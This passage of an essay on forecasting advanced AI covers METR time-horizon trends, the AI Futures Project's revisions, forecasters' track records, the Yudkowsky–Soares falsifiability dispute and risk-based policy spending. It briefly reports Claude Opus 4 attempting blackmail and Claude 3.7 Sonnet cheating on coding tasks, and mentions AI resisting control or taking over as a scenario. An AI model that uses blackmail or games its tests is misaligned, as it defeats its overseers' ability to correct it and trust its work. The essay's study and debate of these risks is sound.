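The longest threshold is 1,200 times the shortest, but choosing it delays the forecast date by only about three years on the faster trend and six on the slower one. The shape of the trend matters just as much. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the remaining doublings take a total of 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in August 2029. On that curve, raising the threshold from one year to 100 years delays the date by less than eight months.

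Forecasting advanced AI is more like forecasting the Parkfield earthquake than an asteroid impact, by the threshold test in the section on narrowing dates. Forecasters can measure AI's progress, but they have to guess the threshold. Measuring progress is also getting harder. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, it added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

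### How the AI Futures model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) turns the time-horizon trend into dates for the group's milestones, in three stages.

The model first forecasts when the automated coder will arrive by extending METR's trend to a guessed threshold, with three corrections. Growth in computing power and research staff may slow, which would slow the trend. AI already helps to improve AI, which speeds the trend up. And if AI eventually outperforms humans on tasks of every length, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

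Progress in the next stage, from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher, depends mainly on "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding helps less and less here because a laboratory has limited computing power for experiments.

In the last stage, AI does all the research, and its improvements may speed up further improvements. The pace then depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. AI gets better at choosing experiments, which shortens the doublings, but good ideas also become harder to find, which lengthens them. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 70% as long as the last, ten doublings take 3.2 years. If each later one instead takes 20% longer than the last, ten doublings take 26 years. In simulations using Eli Lifland's estimates of the inputs,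 and counting only improvements in research taste (the ability to choose good experiments), the median result was that each doubling took 20% longer than the last. Doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% each took at most 70% as long as the last.

Many of the model's inputs are, in the paper's words, "intuitive guesses". Readers can use the model to see which guess most affects the forecast date, but it cannot make the guesses more accurate.

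### Four revisions in twenty months

The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The title gives the year that Kokotajlo and colleagues considered most likely, though people often quoted it as a forecast of the date. Their medians were later, as is usually the case for a distribution with a long right tail.

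| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, slightly stronger than an automated coder | After 2027 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Within 2027 | Within 2027 |

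In December 2025 the group's dates moved later, mostly because it had improved its model. With Lifland's median inputs, the old model's date for the superhuman coder was January 2027, and the new model's was December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that early AI would speed up research less, partly because the old model had a bug and ignored diminishing returns. Slower growth in computing power and staff, the limited supply of computing power for experiments, and revised inputs each added about a year.

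By April, new evidence had moved the forecast dates earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that judgement alone makes the date about six months earlier.

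In August the group switched its main measure to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a simple version with three inputs. If U is the uplift now, U* the uplift of an automated coder, and d the time in which U − 1 doubles, then

time left = d × log₂((U* − 1)/(U − 1)).

Kokotajlo's estimates were U = 2, U* = 20 and d = 5 months, which give 21 months, or May 2028. Changing U* to 32, as the full model implies, moves the date to September 2028. Changing U instead to 1.04, which he treated as roughly a lower bound, moves it to spring 2030. The threshold is less of a problem here than it is with time horizons, but the starting point is more of one, because much of the evidence for it comes from asking people how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents' median estimate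 was that AI had made them three times as fast, but they said it had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR gave reasons to suspect that even the estimate for value was too high.

In August, Kokotajlo got similar dates from three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue, and he saw this as some reason to be more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs to all three. Individual forecasters also still disagreed widely. The middle 80% of Kokotajlo's forecast for an automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

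### A speed-up with a chance of under 4%

METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how fast the company was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

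If progress is 1.9 times as fast and 80% of the increase comes from AI, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues inferred the same figure from the report. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of theirs, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

Such a surprise could mean that the model was wrong, that the 1.7 is too high, or both. The 1.7 is open to doubt. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. With 1.4 in place of 1.9, AI's share of the speed-up would be 1.3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic redacted most of the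 evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80%. But the METR team saw that evidence and still concluded that progress had roughly doubled.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress would be a bigger change than it sounds. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better software. If each supplied half of the old pace, and computing power keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software progress depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the pace of software progress through labour alone takes nine times (3²) as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

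The answer depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments are equally important. If labour has a weight of 70% and experiments 30%, tripling software progress takes 4.8 times the labour. If the weights are reversed, it takes 39 times. Cotra finds some support for the figure of ten in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift at about 12, though these are again self-reports.

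Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate from the 1.7-fold speed-up when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating self-reported uplift gave mid-2028, and extrapolating Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research it had automated gave late 2027. When they kept only the full model's simulations that matched the speed-up, the median was February 2027.

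The February date deserves the least weight. If a model gives an observation a chance of under 4%, fewer than 400 of 10,000 simulations will match it, and those will tend to be the ones with the most extreme inputs. They are a good guide if the model is right and its inputs were too cautious, but if the model has left something out, they show only what a faulty model produces from extreme inputs. The authors say they could not reach strong conclusions about why the model had failed. Their own forecasts, assuming nobody deliberately slows development, were a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

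Mowshowitz took METR's report seriously but did not go as far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and argues that people who changed their forecasts sharply in November should have made much of that change months earlier. The group's last three revisions all moved its forecast to an earlier date, which gives his argument some support, because a forecaster who has used all the available evidence should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. But three revisions in a row would go in the same direction one time in four by chance.

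### What company leaders expect

When *AI 2027* came out, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

Since 2001, Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, has given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to the AI Futures Project. In November 2026 Digg reported that he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. To stay at 50%, Legg needed good news about AI progress to offset the years that passed without AGI. If 20 of the original 50 percentage points lay before 2026, for example, the passing of those years alone would have lowered the chance by 2028 to 30/80, or 37.5%.

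Company leaders know about unreleased models, but they also need to attract investors and staff. Their short-run forecasts have been fairly good. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that they were slightly too optimistic, and that developments they expected in six months took 6 to 18 months. Multiplying Hassabis's forecast of two to three years by the same factor of one to three gives a range of 2028 to 2035. Nobody has tested whether this pattern holds for longer forecasts.

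### The record so far

Forecasters cannot yet score predictions of when AGI will arrive, but they can score many shorter-term forecasts. The table combines results from Todd, the Forecasting Research Institute and the AI Futures Project.

| Forecast | Who made it | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
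| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Median expert | 14% in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Median superforecaster | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
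| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | *AI 2027* | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

(The revenue figures are annualised, meaning the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12.)

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was more optimistic than most of the panel's but still far too low, as he didn't expect 97% until 2030. The 33% result in programming is less dramatic than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that the test had 15 problems at the time, so 33% meant solving five.

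By contrast, *AI 2027* mostly overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026, the group's estimate was 70–90%. The scenario, which critics had called extreme, was therefore more accurate than the median expert on most of these measures, though it still predicted overly fast progress on software tests and overestimated how much AI would speed up research. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

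The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026, 28 years before the researchers' median date of 2054. By October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. If an unsolved problem has the same chance of being solved each year, that median implies about a 4% chance by September 2026, so the researchers were badly wrong but had not ruled the event out. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

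These misses are correlated, so the table is closer to one large surprise than to seven separate ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Someone who failed to foresee those models would have forecast too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons.

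### Why the dates are so far apart

Different definitions explain little of the gap between 2027 and 2050. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. The panel's definition only requires AI to be better than 90% of professionals, yet its hazard implies about a 2% chance over the same period. So the group with the earlier date requires more ability. The panel's definition also requires AGI to be on sale at a limited price, cover every non-physical occupation and convince most of the panel. Those conditions could add several years but are unlikely to add twenty. Earlier surveys also showed that wording can shift people's answers by far more than the literal difference in meaning would justify.

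A second possibility is that people accept the same trend but set different thresholds. By the calculation above, even a 1,200-fold difference in the required horizon moves the date only from 2028 to 2031 if the horizon doubles every four months, or from 2029 to 2035 if it doubles every seven. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, but has found similar growth rates in the areas it has studied. A kind of work in which AI's horizon is 1,000 times shorter than in software would lag by ten doublings, or three to six years, which would move the date into the 2030s but not to 2050.

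So a forecaster who says 2050 must expect the trend to slow sharply, or think that it doesn't capture some necessary ability. There is evidence for the second view. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of problems whose answers a computer can check, but they have no similar supply of research directions known to be good or bad. If research taste improves much more slowly than coding, the superhuman AI researcher could come long after the automated coder.

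There are also reasons to expect a slowdown. Companies cannot keep multiplying the computing power they use for training once training takes most of the computing power they have. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is to trust a trend for about as long as it has lasted. The time-horizon trend began in 2019, so the rule supports extrapolating it until about 2033. However, forecasters who expected a slowdown in 2025 and 2026 were wrong, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica.

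The panel's 20% by 2039 looks too low on this evidence. Its experts answered before the mathematics results and METR's study of Anthropic, and they had predicted slower progress than occurred on nearly every question that has since been settled. But the case for 2027 depends heavily on one uncertain estimate of how fast one company is improving, so a forecaster should give weight to both views. Suppose a forecaster ignores the difference in definitions and gives one-third weight to the AI Futures view, with a 50% chance before 2028, and two-thirds to the panel's, with a 2% chance. The combined chance is 18%. If 2027 passes without the event, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the weight on the faster view should fall to about a fifth. These views can be tested much sooner than most catastrophe forecasts because their probabilities for the same year are so different.

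### Why the errors were mostly late

Impatient forecasters have a reason to predict early dates, and most technology forecasts have been too early. Recently, though, AI forecasts have predicted dates that were too late.

One reason is that most of the questions in the table asked for a score or an amount of revenue on a fixed date, so the incentive to name early dates hardly applied. The researchers surveyed in 2024 were not competing for a prize on the mathematics question. Company leaders do gain from predicting early dates, and they were the main group that forecast faster progress than occurred.

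The forecasters also made ordinary mistakes in reading trends. Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace since 2024 would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He had also misjudged how test scores grow. Low scores grow by multiples, so the same progress that takes a score from 2% to 4% would take it from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a similar error by a METR researcher, whose forecasts for software in 2026 already looked much too conservative a month after they were made.

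The surprisingly early bias also makes the record look more one-sided than it is, because the researchers' forecast of 2054 for mathematics can be scored in 2026 only because the event came early. Forecasts on questions with fixed dates are a fairer sample, and they were also mostly too late, but they cover less than two years. Some famous older AI forecasts were too early. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

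The recent errors also concern AI's test performance and revenue. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026. A forecaster who adjusts for this track record should therefore move the dates for coding and mathematics earlier by more than they move the date when AI can do every office job at a competitive price.

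## What can be argued and decided without a date

In 1939 Leo Szilard helped write a letter warning President Roosevelt that a new and extremely powerful type of bomb was conceivable. The letter gave no date for the first one, and Szilard could not have known that it would take six years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, cite this case to support their own warning. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts the result of building AI far more capable than humans, but not when anyone will build it.

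### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish easy calls from hard calls. An easy call is a prediction that holds however the details turn out. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes their book's example of a lottery ticket. Nobody knows which numbers you will pick or which will come up, but you will almost certainly lose. If there are 300 million equally likely combinations, knowing more about how you choose would not improve the prediction.

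The arrival date of dangerous AI is hard to predict, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page of the book's online supplement. As evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares note that Metaculus forecasts for the first "truly general AI" moved from 2049 to 2037 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023. They add that not knowing when AI will arrive is different from knowing that it is far off. Governments that need to know the date before they act will not act in time.

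The distinction is sound, but it doesn't show that catastrophe from AI is an easy call. A call is easy only if the outcome has about the same probability on every plausible path. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 95% if AI's abilities jump suddenly and 10% if they grow slowly enough for developers to find and fix problems. The overall chance could then be anywhere between 10% and 95%, depending on how likely a sudden jump is. The date also affects the chance, because researchers will have had much longer to work on safety if AI arrives in 2060 than if it arrives in 2027.

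### The missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) argues against waiting for a sign that AGI is close. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill out a questionnaire while smoke came into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded to the smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody did. Of the students who sat with two actors pretending not to care, 10% responded.

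The usual explanation is that people don't want to look panicky, so they stay calm while checking how others react, and they mistake each other's calm for a lack of danger. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky argues that no event will do this for AGI, because people can always explain away an achievement. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, for example, people learned mostly that chess was easier for computers than they had thought. Prominent researchers say they will believe AGI is near when they can see how to build it with their current tools, when their work stops feeling difficult, or when an AI's intelligence impresses them as a person's would. Yudkowsky thinks it will be too late to prepare by then.

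Experts also tend to judge the date by what they know and the tools they have now. But the date depends on the best-informed team, whose progress others may not see, and tools improve quickly. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field could barely do five years earlier. At one conference, he asked a panel of well-known researchers, most of whom thought AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One doubted that programs would score 80–90% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The best result then was 50–60%, and it rose to about 70% soon afterwards.

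Nine years later, the essay looks right about the disagreement, since serious forecasts of advanced AI still range from 2027 to 2050. Yudkowsky also expected embarrassment to make people hesitate to say even "ten years" until AGI was very near, but by 2025 the heads of three leading AI companies had all predicted it within five years. Either AGI is very near or embarrassment held people back less than he expected.

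One reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared the wait for AGI to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, a memoryless process with no sign that the last roll is near. Another reader pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. That suggests people could get around Yudkowsky's conclusion by agreeing in advance on a sign and on what they will do when they see it.

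### What could count against a claim with no date

If a prediction has no deadline, the fact that it hasn't come true yet never proves it wrong. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a broader version of this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares. They have an interest in the dispute, since critics say that their own work on AI will destroy the world. They consider a theory about how AI training works unfalsifiable in practice if it makes predictions about future superintelligent systems but none about earlier ones. This doesn't require evidence from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

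Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendly behaviour is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it until it behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker's homemade cookies could likewise be part of a plot to poison the office, but that the idea is implausible without specific evidence. The analogy is imperfect, because we know much more about why people share food than about what training does to an AI.

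*The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* objects that the case for catastrophe is a list of alternative routes, so whenever critics rule one out, another appears. An argument can reasonably list many routes, because critics can still lower the total probability by ruling some out. If ten independent routes each have a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 40%, and ruling out five lowers it to 23%. The argument becomes impossible to refute only if its defenders add a new route every time critics rule one out.

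In *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, Yudkowsky answers demands for past evidence with a dialogue about a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money. The scheme's spokesperson dismisses theoretical warnings because everyone who invested has received 144% of their money after two years. The payments are real, but they don't show that the scheme is safe unless whatever produced them will continue.

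The example also shows how to test a warning that has no date. A critic who says that a scheme will collapse "eventually" may be unable to name the year, but an auditor can still check whether it earns enough to cover its payments. If it does, the critic was wrong. Several findings could do the same for the claim that powerful AI would have motives its developers did not intend:

- Developers predict how each new model will behave in situations unlike its training, including when it has new powers, and they keep being right.
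- Remedies that work on weak models keep working on much stronger ones.
- Researchers learn to read a model's internal computations and find that its friendly behaviour comes from the motives it appears to come from.
- AI spends a long time at a level where it can resist control in some situations but not take over, and developers correct the problems they find.

Barnett and colleagues think the evidence already supports them, because language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as OpenAI found and patched problems. Yudkowsky and Soares point to cases such as Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare and resembles human misconduct more than alien drives. Each side can fit the other's evidence into its own account because neither said beforehand how likely it thought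 that evidence was.

Stating probabilities would fix this, and nobody would have to name a year for the catastrophe. Suppose one side gives a 50% chance that each new generation of models will show a specified kind of serious misbehaviour, and the other gives 10%. One generation that showed it would favour the first view by 5 to 1, while five generations without it would favour the second by (0.9/0.5)⁵, or about 19 to 1.

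*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that evidence may never settle such disputes, even between ideal reasoners. Two theories can fit everything seen before a catastrophe equally well, and people who hold them can interpret the same event in opposite ways. If a new model finds many unknown security flaws, one person may conclude that AI's abilities are growing faster than our control over them, while another expects the scare to prompt regulation and lower the risk. People can disagree in this way, but the essay goes too far in claiming that a thousand years of safe AI would leave the dispute unresolved. According to the book's title, disaster follows once anyone builds superintelligence, so living safely alongside it for a long time would refute the book.

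The track record of the people making the claim is also evidence. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* lists earlier predictions by Yudkowsky that it describes as dramatic and overconfident. Those predictions are a reason not to take his conclusions on trust, but they do not identify an error in his argument.

### Whether AI extinction probabilities should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a numerical probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

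The first way to estimate a risk is to count similar events. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* recounts that in 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish records to show that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six, and anyone could check his sums. No comparable records exist for AI. According to titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, extending a trend in deaths caused by AI would probably give a tiny risk, but that figure would describe present systems, not the ones people worry about. The second way is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but no such theory covers technical progress and politics. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of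 extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%.

A good forecasting record doesn't justify trusting these numbers, they argue, because exaggerating small risks barely affects a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probabilities. One reports them exactly, and the other never reports less than 1%. Telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

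Those figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck on ordinary events hides the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score, or only about 1,000 if all the events had true chances below 1%. An insurer could therefore detect this kind of exaggeration. The objection still holds for AI extinction, because nobody has 1,000 comparable events to ask about.

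Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could not reasonably reject, and that a hunch is not enough. They oppose restrictions on AI development and prefer policies that help across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They still see a use for forecasts of AI milestones, which people can check.

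In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that they should also ask whether their preferred policies would do enough if the risk is high. This is the strongest reply to them, because requiring a policy to be worthwhile if the risk is negligible, but not if it is high, treats the low estimate as the safe assumption.

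In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, defended the use of numerical forecasts. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, newspapers published confident and contradictory predictions, while the Metaculus forecast of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before it happened. But those forecasters could follow troop movements, and their question had a deadline.

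Hickman's other example unintentionally supports her case. She imagines someone who puts the risk of human extinction from AI at one in a million, thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand after such an attack. These numbers are inconsistent, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. If the person had said only that the risk was "negligible" and that an attack would be "worrying", nobody could have spotted the contradiction.

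### How much a yearly rate justifies spending

Policymakers rarely need a precise probability. They need to know whether it is high enough to justify a particular measure, a point that a contributor to Marcus's newsletter makes about AI risk. Let p be the yearly chance of a catastrophe, L the loss it would cause, and r the share of that loss that preparation would prevent on average. Then

value of preparation per year = p × L × r.

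Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, somewhat less than the $13.8 trillion in lost output that the International Monetary Fund expected from COVID-19 by the end of 2024. If preparation cuts the expected loss by a fifth, these are the most it is worth spending:

| Yearly chance | Expected loss per year | Justified spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $2 billion |
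| 0.01% | $1 billion | $0.2 billion |

The calculation doesn't use a date, but knowing the date would save a lot of money. If preparation costs $5 billion a year and the yearly chance of the catastrophe is 1%, a government will spend $500 billion on average before it happens. If the government knew the date and needed three years to prepare, it could spend only $15 billion. The programme is a good investment even without a date, because it prevents a $2 trillion loss when the catastrophe comes.

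The decision does depend on the rate. The $5 billion programme is worthwhile if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above 0.25%, so someone who puts it at 1% should support the programme and someone who puts it at 0.01% should not. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that both figures sound low to most people, but 1% justifies a hundred times as much spending as 0.01%.

A policymaker who cannot choose between estimates of 1% and 0.01% for the probability of a catastrophe should average them. If each is equally likely to be right, the average is about 0.5%, which justifies spending $10 billion a year. A high estimate therefore still matters when it is in doubt. But a high enough estimate can dominate the average, so the policymaker needs a reason for the weight they give it. If the higher estimate here gets a weight of only 1%, the average is 0.02% and the justified spending is $0.4 billion a year.

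*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* proposes that even a 1% chance that technology we can't be confident of surviving will arrive within a decade should prompt precautions and urgent research. If we treat this as a 1% chance of a $10 trillion loss, or about 0.1% a year, spending $2 billion a year would be justified according to the table. Human extinction would be far worse than a $10 trillion loss, so it would justify spending more. How much more depends on whether we count only people now alive or also all the generations that would never exist. Narayanan and Kapoor object that counting future generations makes preventing extinction everyone's top priority at almost any probability. Counting only people now alive avoids that problem, and a 1% risk to billions of lives would still justify drastic measures.

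### When preparation takes longer than the warning

Waiting for a sign before preparing works only if the sign leaves enough time to prepare. If building vaccine factories takes three years and the first clear sign of a pandemic comes six months before its peak, a government that waits will finish two and a half years after the peak, even if the sign is perfectly reliable. If the chance of a pandemic is 1% a year, a government that starts now has about a 97% chance of finishing before one arrives.

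Governments can also pay for research in advance that shortens the response to a catastrophe. Drug companies had COVID-19 vaccines ready 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, because other scientists had spent years studying RNA vaccines and related coronaviruses. Paying for that research did not require knowing which virus would come or when.

Yudkowsky applies similar reasoning to AI, borrowing an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien fleet due to arrive in thirty years, a government might reasonably leave some preparations until later. But it should have a schedule listing those preparations and how long each will take, and without one it is probably procrastinating.

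Some preparations also help against several dangers. Nathaniel Cooke, who introduces forecasters to disaster research, explains that the harm depends on the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and how well they can cope and respond. A village can strengthen its buildings and train rescuers without knowing when an earthquake will strike, and the rescuers will be useful in a flood too. This approach helps less against a hostile superintelligence, which might expose everyone. Cooke suggests asking instead how people would come to create such a hazard and where someone could intervene.

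### The warnings before COVID-19

Officials had plenty of warning that a pandemic would come, but none of the main warnings gave a year. In 2016 a commission convened by the US National Academy of Medicine estimated that pandemics cost the world an average of about $60 billion a year and proposed spending another $4.5 billion a year on preparation. By the formula above, this spending would be worthwhile if it reduced the expected loss by at least 7.5%. Governments did not provide money on that scale.

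The warnings continued in 2019. In January the US intelligence agencies told Congress that the country remained vulnerable to a pandemic. From January to August, American officials rehearsed their response to an imagined flu pandemic that came from China and killed 586,000 Americans. The exercise exposed confusion over who was in charge. In September an international board set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people.

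During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the United States distributed about 85 million N95 masks from its national stockpile, and it never replaced most of them. In March 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million, while officials estimated that the country could need 3.5 billion in a year. Britain rehearsed a flu pandemic in 2016 and found that its plans could not cope with a severe one, but it had carried out fewer than half of the exercise's recommendations when COVID-19 arrived.

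Britain also prepared for the wrong disease. Its 2017 risk register ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest dangers but listed up to 100 deaths for any other new infectious disease. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. South Korea did better at first, partly because an outbreak of MERS, also caused by a coronavirus, had killed 38 people there in 2015. After that outbreak, the government changed the law to allow emergency approval of new tests, and it approved its first COVID-19 test in early February 2020.

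The absence of a date doesn't explain these failures well, because South Korea had no date either. It had, however, recently experienced a disaster, so COVID-19 cannot show how much preparation people will support for an unprecedented danger.

### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a swine flu virus that scientists thought was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests suggested that about 230 soldiers had caught it. David Sencer, the director of the Centers for Disease Control, wrote of a "strong possibility" of a widespread epidemic the next winter but gave no probability. On 24 March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American.

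Vaccinations began on 1 October. Nobody had found the virus spreading anywhere else by then, and no pandemic followed. About 45 million people received the vaccine in ten weeks. The government stopped the campaign in December after reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people, or about 450 cases, and about 30 people died.

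That outcome does not prove the decision was wrong. The 1918 pandemic killed about 675,000 Americans, which would be 1.4 million in the 1976 population. If vaccinating a fifth of the population prevented a fifth of those deaths, the campaign would have saved about 290,000 lives in a pandemic that bad. Counting only deaths, the campaign was worthwhile if the chance of such a pandemic was above about one in 10,000.

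But the government could also have made the vaccine in the spring and stored it. Suppose waiting for a second outbreak before vaccinating would have halved the benefit. Vaccinating everyone in advance would then have been better only if the chance of a pandemic was above about one in 5,000. By October, after eight months without spread, the chance may have been lower than that, but officials had no estimate to compare with it. In their 1978 review of the affair, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised the government for deciding to make the vaccine and to use it at the same time, and for not planning when to reconsider.

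Officials had to decide early, on weak evidence, whether to make the vaccine, because production took months. They could have waited to learn more before deciding whether to give it, since that took weeks.

### Dupuy's fixed catastrophe

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks better estimates will not make people act. His *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse* (2005) argues that the main obstacle is disbelief, not uncertainty: "we do not believe what we know". The philosopher Henri Bergson, for example, recalled that before August 1914 a war with Germany had seemed both probable and impossible. Preventing a catastrophe makes the problem worse, because the catastrophe still seems impossible and the effort looks wasted.

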